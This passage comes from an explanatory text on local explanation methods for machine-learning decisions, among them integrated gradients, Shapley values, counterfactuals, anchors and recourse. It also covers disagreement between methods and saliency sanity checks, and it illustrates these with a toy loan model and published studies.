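The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. An input's share is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The shares should add up to the difference between the two outputs, so developers can check whether they have used enough points.

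The method works on the toy model if the yes/no features can take values between 0 and 1. On the way from A=B=C=1 to the first applicant, income and address fall together from 1 to 0. The gradient for income is 30 + 20C, which falls from 50 to 30 and averages 40. The gradient for address is 20A, which falls from 20 to 0 and averages 10. Multiplying each average by the feature's change of −1 gives shares of −40 for income and −10 for address, the same as the Shapley shares.

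Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, because that input is always the smaller one on the straight line from the baseline to the final values. Shapley values give each input half, because the output doesn't change until both inputs have been switched, whichever goes first. Sundararajan and colleagues say it is somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

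They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a row of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. The formula multiplies by each input's difference from the baseline, so when the baseline is black, a black pixel gets no credit, however much it matters to the picture. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data in tables rarely has a neutral baseline. For example, setting a loan applicant's income, debts and age to zero doesn't describe a neutral applicant.

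### Heat maps for images and text

A list of shares for ten thousand pixels is too long to read, so software displays the shares as a heat map over the image. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that grades eye damage from diabetes, colouring pixels green where they raised the score for the predicted grade and red where they lowered it. The colours were concentrated on a few lesions, with green around the edges and red inside, which suggests that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. LIME instead divides the image into patches, keeps the most important ones visible and greys out the rest.

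For text, the same approach highlights words. In a model that guesses what type of answer a question calls for, integrated gradients highlighted "how many" as a sign of a number, which is sensible. It also highlighted "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, though the name is not a sensible clue. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism, so its accuracy would probably not have held up outside that dataset.

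Heat maps show which parts of an image affected the model's output, but often not what about those parts mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia covers the whole picture, so keeping or removing patches can't reveal that the model relies on it. Highlighted words can mislead in a similar way if the model responds to a combination of words, because the colours apply only to individual words.

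### Each number belongs to a comparison

The table shows the results for the first applicant, who scored 40 throughout. Shares are points gained or lost relative to a reference. Slopes are the points a fitted line adds when an input changes from no to yes, so they stay positive even where the applicant has a no.

| Method and comparison | Income | Payments | Address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley share, reference A=B=C=1 (90) | −40 | 0 | −10 |
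| Shapley share, reference A=B=1, C=0 (70) | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share, average of all eight kinds (50) | −17.5 | +10 | −2.5 |
| Slope, all eight inputs weighted equally | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Slope, all eight inputs, weight falling to a third per change | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Slope, applicant and three nearest neighbours | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Each of these is correct for a different comparison, but somebody who sees only "income −40, address −10" can't tell which comparison produced those numbers. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its reference case or, for LIME, its neighbourhood.

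Merrick and Taly showed this effect in real lending data. They trained a model on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and explained why it rejected a borrower with a high income. The borrower's predicted risk of default was 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts added 0.10, address added 0.03, and credit score, income and existing debts added nothing. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, recently opened accounts still added the most, 0.11, but credit score and income now added 0.02 each and debts added 0.03.

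Other fields have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, cites work in which changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zero to an average reversed the sign of most features' attributions, for the same model and input. It argues that this counts as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or present the result as the one true attribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that a baseline of average conditions explains why a forecast differs from the forecast for average conditions. That is little help to someone who wants to know how a small change in today's conditions would affect the forecast. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on networks that model physical systems, advises researchers to report the baseline with the attribution.

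An explanation should at least state its comparison, but some comparisons are more useful than others. Merrick and Taly want the person who asks for the explanation to choose the references. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays. By the same reasoning, a good reference for the first applicant is the approved applicant with A=1, B=1 and C=0, who differs only in having a steady income. Using the reference with a score of 90 makes the recent move count too, although the move didn't keep this applicant from getting a loan.

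How much each input counts also depends on whether one explains the score or the decision. If we return to the reference of A=B=C=1 but count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, only the change in income flips the decision, in either ordering. Income therefore gets the whole −1 and address gets 0, whereas address got a fifth of the gap when we explained the difference in scores between the same two people.

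### What a reader may not infer

Changing the feature with the largest share may not change the decision, so the shares are not a reliable guide to what an applicant should change. For example, an applicant with no steady income, a missed payment and a recent move scores 20. Compared with A=B=C=1, the shares are −40 for income, −20 for payments and −10 for address. Income accounts for more than half the gap, but a steady income alone would raise the score only to 50, and the lender would still refuse.

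A share of zero can be just as misleading. The second refused applicant, who scores 50, is identical to one of the approved applicants except that the approved applicant has a clean record. When the two are compared, payments get −20 and address gets 0. Address gets 0 only because both people moved recently, and a longer stay would also have got the loan approved. Finding the changes that would reverse a decision is a separate task with its own methods.

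The sign of an input's share also doesn't show which way to change that input to raise the output. Kumar and colleagues use a model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)², which peaks at x = 1. If x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0. Somebody with x = 1 has an output of 2, so x gets a share of +2. Changing x in either direction would lower their output, but the positive share might lead them to conclude that a higher x would raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of inference can fail quite generally for SHAP and integrated gradients.

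The shares also don't show what causes what outside the model. A share of −40 for income means that the lender's formula takes off points for lacking a steady income, relative to the reference. It doesn't show that a steady income makes people repay, since a model can add points for a feature that merely predicts repayment. Chen and colleagues stress that the marginal version changes the input values and doesn't represent changes to the things in the world they describe.

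In real life, changing one feature often changes others. Suppose a model gives a score of 20 to someone who has no steady income, has missed a payment, and has lived in the same town for years. If only income changed, the score would be 70. But if the only steady job is in another town, the person would also have to move, and the score would be 50. An explanation of what a real change would do needs to account for such links, and *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends a third, causal way of filling in missing features for that purpose. This method requires at least partial knowledge of which features influence which, and Chen and colleagues note that in the vast majority of applications nobody knows the full causal picture.

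## What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people who receive automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to publish it.

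The feature with the largest share in an attribution may not be able to reverse the decision by itself. A counterfactual avoids this problem because someone has run the altered input through the model. For the first refused applicant in the toy loan model (no steady income, no missed payment, a recent move), the shortest counterfactual is a steady income, which raises the score from 40 to 70. It leaves out the recent move, although one Shapley attribution gave the move a share of −10.

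### Searching for the nearest approved case

To train a model, a learning procedure holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input. If $x$ is the real input, $x'$ an altered one, $f$ the model and $y'$ the desired output, they look for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

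The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output. The term $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the altered input and the real one, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to that distance. In practice, the computer finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

For the first applicant, let the desired score be 70, the lowest passing score in the table, and let each changed feature add 1 to the distance. Changing nothing leaves the score 30 points short, which gives a total of 900λ. Adding a steady income raises the score to 70 and gives a total of 1, so it is the best choice once λ exceeds 1/900. A longer stay alone doesn't raise the score, so its total is 900λ + 1, which is always worse than changing nothing.

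With a large model, the search can stop at an input that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### What counts as near

The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the answers for one student with a below-average prediction.

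| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (The student's real values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Sum of squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Sum of squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Sum of absolute changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is far outside the normal range. The search chose it because grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens, so without scaling a huge change in grades looks small. Wachter and colleagues recommend the measure in the last row:

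$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between people's values for feature $k$ and the median of those values. A few extreme incomes barely affect it.

Using absolute changes also tends to produce explanations that mention few features, which makes them easier to communicate and understand. Suppose two features are equally good at raising a score, and the applicant needs two units of change in total. With squared changes, changing one feature by two units gives a total of 4, while changing each feature by one unit gives a total of 2, so the search changes both features. With absolute changes, both options total 2, and if one feature is even slightly more effective, the search changes only that one.

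Scaling by the spread of the data doesn't measure how hard a change is, though. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine a lender whose data equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either an extra year or an extra $8,000. The lender with the $5,000 rate would suggest the year and the competitor would suggest the money, but neither rate depends on this applicant's prospects of a raise.

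### Plausible inputs and possible changes

A nearby input may not describe anything that could exist. In the law school data, race takes the value 0 or 1, but the search at first gave the student in the table a race of −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by allowing only the two real values. The problem is harder to fix for images. A barely visible change to a photograph can make a classifier give it a completely different label. Such a change fits the definition of a counterfactual, but it explains little, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the range of real images. Later methods therefore look for counterfactuals that resemble the data, a requirement called plausibility.

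Another requirement is actionability, which restricts the search to features that the person can change. For example, an applicant who wants to reapply can't act on being told that they would have been approved if they were younger. But the restriction can hide the reason for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues warn that if a decision largely depended on race, advice that mentions only changeable features could persuade the applicant that the outcome had been under their control. So a lender that leaves out fixed features is giving the applicant advice, and may still owe them an explanation of the refusal.

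### Two true answers

The second refused applicant, who has a steady income, a missed payment and a recent move, could raise their score from 50 to 70 with either a clean payment record or a longer stay at their address. Each option takes one change and adds 20 points, so the objective function ranks them equally and someone has to choose which to report.

The choice of explanation matters to the applicant. If the missed payment never happened, an explanation that mentions only the address gives them no reason to check the payment record. If the record is right, they can't undo the missed payment and may do better to stay at their current address, unless they have a job waiting elsewhere. The lender usually doesn't know which of these situations the applicant is in.

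There can be many more ways to reverse a larger model's decision, some of which require several changes at once. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes a rejected college application where changing any one of three minimal sets of features could reverse the decision: the interview alone, the exam score and the essay, or the grade average and the essay.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several diverse counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues see the appeal, since applicants know their own circumstances, but point out that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which many lenders want to keep secret. A lender that picks just one can serve its own interests. It could explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was available. Telling the second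 applicant about both routes would reveal very little about the model, so secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding options when there are only a few short ones.

### Conditions that settle the decision

Another way to explain a decision is to identify features that, if held fixed, would keep it the same whatever happened to the others. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call such a rule an anchor. In a model that judges whether a review is positive, the words "not bad" together almost guarantee a positive verdict. LIME, their earlier method, would give "not" a positive weight in that phrase, so a reader might wrongly expect "not" to make a positive verdict more likely in "not good" too. With an anchor, it is clear when the rule applies. In a model trained on Lending Club loans, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

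An anchor can have exceptions. Its precision is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule for which the model gives the original output, and Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that the rule applies to. The basic search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each condition that is true of the case. It estimates the precision of each resulting rule by running the model on random samples, keeps the condition that gives the highest precision, and repeats until the rule is precise enough.

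The search for the first applicant's anchor compares three conditions. If all eight kinds of applicant in the toy model are equally common, the lender refuses 50% of people with no missed payment, 75% of those who moved recently and 100% of those without a steady income, who can score at most 40. "No steady income" is therefore the anchor, with a coverage of one half.

For the second applicant, a missed payment alone and a recent move alone each have a precision of 75%. Together they have a precision of 100%, so the two form the anchor. The applicant's steady income is not part of it, because the lender would refuse this applicant with or without it.

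Precision depends on who is in the sample. If fewer than 5% of the sampled people with a missed payment had both a steady income and a long stay, "a missed payment" would pass the 95% test by itself. The second applicant might then conclude that the missed payment alone determined the decision, although a longer stay would have reversed it.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) deals with sufficient conditions that allow no exceptions, which a computer establishes by logical reasoning about the model instead of by sampling. Every sufficient set of features must include at least one feature from every set of changes that can reverse the decision. Otherwise, one could make those changes while holding the sufficient features fixed, and the decision would flip. For the second applicant, changing payments alone or address alone is enough to reverse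 the decision, so a sufficient set must contain both.

For the first applicant, the anchor and the counterfactual both involve income. The anchor guarantees a refusal as long as the applicant has no steady income, while the counterfactual guarantees approval with one only if the other features stay the same. If the applicant finds a job and then misses a payment, the score is 50 and the lender refuses again. Barocas and colleagues note that people can easily run into this problem when nobody has told them which features to keep unchanged. Ignatiev and colleagues propose an explanation that lists both the changes to make and the features to keep. For this applicant, it would be "get a steady income and keep a clean payment record", which guarantees approval even if the address changes.

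### From the model to the world

Recourse means steps that a person could take to get a different decision in future. A counterfactual describes an altered list of features, and it may not translate into such steps. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the usual advice:

- Changing a feature corresponds to a clear action.
- The training data show which changes are comparable in size.
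- The advice can ignore the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, has only two outcomes, and is monotonic, meaning that more of a good thing never hurts.

The first assumption fails when one action changes several features. Suppose a lender looks at income and time in the current job. An applicant told to earn more may move to a better-paid job, which raises income but resets time in the job, and the lender may refuse again. If the applicant waits for a raise instead, both features improve, and a smaller raise than recommended may be enough. Advice about a loan can also conflict with other plans. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay just to improve a loan application.

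If a model isn't monotonic, overshooting a counterfactual's target can be as bad as falling short of it. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Similarly, the counterfactual about an income of £45,000 doesn't guarantee approval at £50,000 unless the lender also explains how the model behaves between those incomes. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. If we know only that a model's output varies smoothly, a single counterfactual doesn't reduce the complexity of the set of models it could be. It does if we also know a limit on how quickly the output can change.

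Wachter and colleagues leave out the causal links between features because they are hard to establish and harder to explain to the public. They argue that treating features as independent is sensible for checking records. This seems right, because if the second applicant's missed payment is a clerical error, correcting it changes no other feature. The argument doesn't extend to recourse, where the applicant has to act and the links matter.

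A lender could try to tailor its advice by learning more about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade the privacy of the people whose autonomy the explanation is supposed to protect. Offering a choice of routes doesn't require this information, so it seems the better remedy where the lender can accept disclosing them.

### Why similar people can get different advice

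Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can always give applicants useful advice and also give similar applicants similar advice, though it seems reasonable to want both. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a good enough result is within the person's reach, it points in a direction that leads to one. An attribution is robust if a small change in the input never makes it jump. Under mild conditions, for any way of measuring what people want from the model, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

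A model with one input $x$ and output $x^2$ shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by 2 and can change $x$ by up to 2 in either direction. Above 0.5 only an increase in $x$ works, below −0.5 only a decrease works, and in between either works. An attribution that provides recourse must be positive above 0.5 and negative below −0.5, so if it never jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it indicates no direction, even though both directions would work.

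The theorem also covers counterfactuals, since the recommended change can be treated as an attribution. Counterfactuals always provide recourse when it is within reach, so they lose robustness. Fokkema and colleagues describe a model that refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. Every way out is equally short from the exact centre, so two people very close together on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice.

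This doesn't make the advice wrong, and Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse ahead of robustness. The conflict disappears for some simple models, such as linear ones where the only goal is approval, but adding a single squared term can bring it back. Reporting a set of options instead of one is more promising, because the whole set can change gradually even where the nearest option changes abruptly. The second applicant, like someone at the centre of the circle, has two equally short ways out, which is another reason to report both.

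### When the lender changes the model

Following advice takes months or years, and lenders routinely retrain their models in the meantime, so the advice may be out of date before anybody can act on it. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan whatever the new model's output.

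The advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) describes a company that uses a model to screen applicants for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches people to program. GitHub activity is mostly a sign that someone can already program, and software can fake it with automatic daily entries. If rejected applicants respond to the advice by faking activity, it stops predicting skill, and the retrained model ignores it.

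König and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on a college admissions task built from real data. They compared three kinds of advice. Ordinary counterfactuals and a causal version of them are designed to change the model's prediction, while the third kind is designed to make the person actually qualified. The researchers made mere signs of qualification easier to change than its causes, then refitted each model on data that included people who had followed the advice. In the admissions task, the acceptance rate among these people dropped by nearly 80% for both methods designed to change the prediction. For the advice designed to make people qualified, acceptance rates stayed the same in every setting.

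Even advice to change a real cause can fail in theory. In an example by König and colleagues, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least 50%. The rejected applicants have less autonomy, which the data doesn't record, so only about 18% would be qualified after getting a degree. Once these new degree holders make up a fifth of the data, the share of all degree holders who are qualified falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects every degree holder. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions about the unrecorded causes, and it didn't happen in their experiments. But such advice requires causal knowledge, which is rarely complete.

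The second applicant's two options could differ in the same way. If many people learned to leave an old address on file, a long stay at one address might stop predicting repayment, and a retrained model might drop the 20-point bonus. An applicant who had waited two years at the same address would then still score 50. The other option may therefore be much safer, even though the two counterfactuals are equally short today.

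Another approach is to give advice that would satisfy most of the models that might replace the current one. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi tested three such methods on 39 datasets, in 7,020 runs. They use "robust" for advice that survives a change of model, whereas Fokkema and colleagues use it for advice that varies little between similar people. The advice most likely to survive steered people towards the most common kinds of past approvals, which usually reflect the majority group. In most settings, advice that survived more often came with larger gaps between groups in how much people had to change.

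Ganesh and colleagues reply that the lender should help keep past advice valid. Many models can be about equally accurate, so a lender could train several replacements and deploy the one under which the most past advice still leads to approval. If each replacement independently had a 50% chance of approving a person who followed the advice, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten would do so ($1-(1-0.5)^{10}$). The real gain is smaller, because the lender must use one model for everybody and the replacements may disagree about whom to approve. In the experiments, choosing among ten models helped most where about half of the advice would otherwise have stayed valid, and choosing among a hundred helped more. The choice made little difference where almost none of the advice would have stayed valid.

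Choosing a model in this way protects only people who return to the same lender, while advice that works for many possible models may also help people who apply elsewhere. A binding promise to lend to everyone who makes the recommended changes would protect returning applicants more fully. It would also give the lender a reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay.

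## How far can an explanation of one decision be trusted?

A trustworthy explanation has to be faithful, meaning it matches what drove the model's output. It should also be stable, so that applicants with nearly the same details and the same result get similar explanations. Finally, the reader should learn something about the model that the output didn't already reveal. "The lender refused you because you scored 40 and needed 60" is perfectly faithful to the toy loan model, but an applicant who already knows the score and the threshold learns nothing from it.

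Nobody knows the true reasons for a large model's decision, so researchers can't check an explanation against them directly. Instead, they compare explanation methods with one another, damage the model to see whether the explanation changes, or prove what a given kind of explanation can reveal.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same output, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because they knew that a LIME slope and a Shapley share are different quantities. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal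 in one explanation and against it in another.

To measure how much explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on models trained on four datasets, covering criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in several cases, meaning that their rankings of the seven features were closer to opposite than to identical. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan data, which have 20 features. It was severe for news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated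 gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

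Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the first refused applicant (A=0, B=1, C=0), the gradient of the toy model is 30 for income, 20 for payments and 0 for address. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 0, 20 and 0. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers if the reference case is all zeros. Income therefore ranks first in one explanation and gets zero in the other two. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models, where the plain gradient consistently disagreed with the other two methods, which agreed with each other. The gradient shows what gaining an income would do, while the other methods compare the applicant with someone who also has no income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". *GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements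 to how methods fill in missing features and divide up joint effects, and searches for groups of cases where the explanations agree.

The settings of a single method can also cause disagreement between explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning not to rely on one explanation without further checks. It adds that methods can agree and still be wrong.

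*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same method, SHAP, to different models and finds that it gives different attributions even when the models make the same predictions. Suppose everyone in a lender's records who has a steady income also has a pension plan. A model could use either feature and make the same decisions about all of them, and SHAP would attribute the decisions to whichever feature the model used. Each explanation would be faithful to its model, but an applicant with an income and no pension plan would get a different decision from each model. A faithful explanation can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice made in training.

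Another test, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much its accuracy falls. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings on this test, and that the methods' relative performance varied by dataset. But the retrained model can rely on other features, so the test shows which features carry information that is hard to replace, rather than which ones the original model used.

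### Heat maps from scrambled networks

A trained network whose parameters are replaced with random numbers can no longer recognise anything, so an explanation of its output should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They randomised one layer after another, from the output back to the input, and drew a new heat map each time. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

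The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its heat maps, and those of a hybrid called Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. This helps explain why people found them convincing, since a crisp outline of a bird seems like a good reason for the label "bird".

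The integrated gradients heat map still showed the bird after several layers had been randomised, but the signs of the pixels' shares were scrambled. With signs counted, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Somebody judging the map by eye could easily have missed this change.

Later work supported part of this result and limited the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these images, because it highlighted the right object and its heat maps looked different from those of a random network. The test's outcome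 therefore depends on the task. A photograph with a single central object is probably a poor test, because even an untrained network may respond most to that object.

Researchers still use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a complementary check, citing its published shortcomings. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied it to integrated gradients, using a weather-forecasting network and five randomised copies. The method passed, because the random copies' explanations always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops the idea into a statistical test for claims about a network's inner workings. A researcher repeats the analysis on networks with random parameters and accepts a finding only if the trained network's result stands out from theirs. This test eliminated some false discoveries and made other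 effects much smaller when applied to probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from a network's internal activity.

Passing a randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model. A method that coloured the pixels according to a jumbled copy of the network's parameters would also pass, even though it would explain nothing.

### Different models with the same attribution

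A feature can get the same share in two models whose scores move in opposite directions when it changes. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give 50 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 60 to the reference case, who earns £60,000. The first lender's score rises steadily between those incomes, while the second's falls to 45 at £35,000 before climbing to 60. SHAP and integrated gradients give income a share of −10 in both cases, because income is the only feature and the shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. But a £5,000 raise would increase the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second.

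Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this into a theorem about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the whole gap, which is the efficiency axiom under another name. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

The proof generalises the example of the two lenders. It fixes the model's behaviour, which can be anything, inside a window around the applicant's value of some feature, with some of the reference cases outside the window. Adjusting the model outside the window changes the average over the reference cases, and this can give the feature any share. The feature can therefore get the same share in a model whose output rises inside the window as in one whose output falls there.

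Now suppose somebody uses the share to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output. Let specificity be the chance that they correctly identify a rising model, and sensitivity the chance that they correctly identify a falling one, each taken for the model on which they do worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to be better than guessing. The theorem applies to any class of models that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which covers most neural networks. It doesn't apply if the reader knows that the model is linear, since the attributions then give the right answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the two in question. They just can't guarantee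 a correct answer about how the model behaves near the applicant.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions may work much better on a particular lender's model than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested 10 neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change a feature, and whether they could show if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, probably because those models were fairly simple, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results suggest that SHAP often fails on these two questions in practice.

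Both questions have a more direct answer, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose that the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and one wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a range $\delta$. Running the model on $n$ random values from that range never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

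$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L$ = 1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.05, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. A lender could do that many runs for a few specific questions, but someone has to choose the questions first.

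### Ruling out other models

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation tells the reader anything about the model beyond the output. Suppose the reader knows only that the lender's model belongs to some set of possible models. Once the applicant has a score, only the models that give this applicant that score remain possible. Call this set $F_{\text{predict}}$. Once the applicant has an explanation too, only the models that would also produce the same explanation remain. Call this smaller set $F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

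$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(F_{\text{predict}})$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. To calculate it, one picks $n$ cases at random, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the model in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is how well that best model matches, averaged over many repetitions. If a set can match almost any labels, knowing that the lender's model belongs to it does not help predict other decisions.

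For example, suppose the reader knows that a score is a straight-line function of income, and that £30,000 earns 50 points. Many lines fit those facts, but if the lender adds that the score rises by one point per £1,000, only one does, and the reader can work out that £40,000 earns 60. If the function could instead have tiny, steep wiggles, the slope at exactly £30,000 might belong to one of them, so the reader can't use it to predict the score at £40,000. The explanation still rules out some models, but the remaining set is just as complex as before.

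Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the main kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient has a known limit on its size and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP (marginal version) | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
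| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any smooth function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the output has a known limit on how fast it can change |

The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP uses the model's outputs for many other people. It holds because an applicant's shares depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that match the applicant exactly in at least one feature. If features such as income can take any value, almost nobody matches. A deep enough tree can produce the required shares using those few cases and give nearly any output for everyone else.

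An explanation can also be informative without such knowledge if it covers a whole region of cases. An anchor with no exceptions does this, because everyone who satisfies the rule gets the same decision. So does a counterfactual that is provably the nearest one, because nobody closer to the applicant gets a different decision. The usual search methods don't guarantee that they find the nearest counterfactual. A gradient becomes informative if its size has a known limit and the lender guarantees that it changes little within a stated distance of the applicant.

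The negative results apply to a reader who knows very little about the model. Lenders know a good deal about their own models and could disclose some of it. The definition also concerns only what the reader can infer about other cases. The first applicant can learn from a counterfactual that a steady income would bring approval if nothing else changed, which is useful even if it is uninformative in the formal sense. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that explanation methods work by probing the model on other cases, so it is fair to judge them by what they reveal about those cases. Their reply is convincing for recourse, since other things about an applicant usually change before they reapply, but less so for an applicant who only wants to find an error in their file.

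The theory also does not yet measure how informative an explanation is. Some accurate image classifiers have outputs that curve only gently, so a model may be simple enough to explain and still be accurate, but nobody has established how simple it must be.

### Stating where an explanation holds

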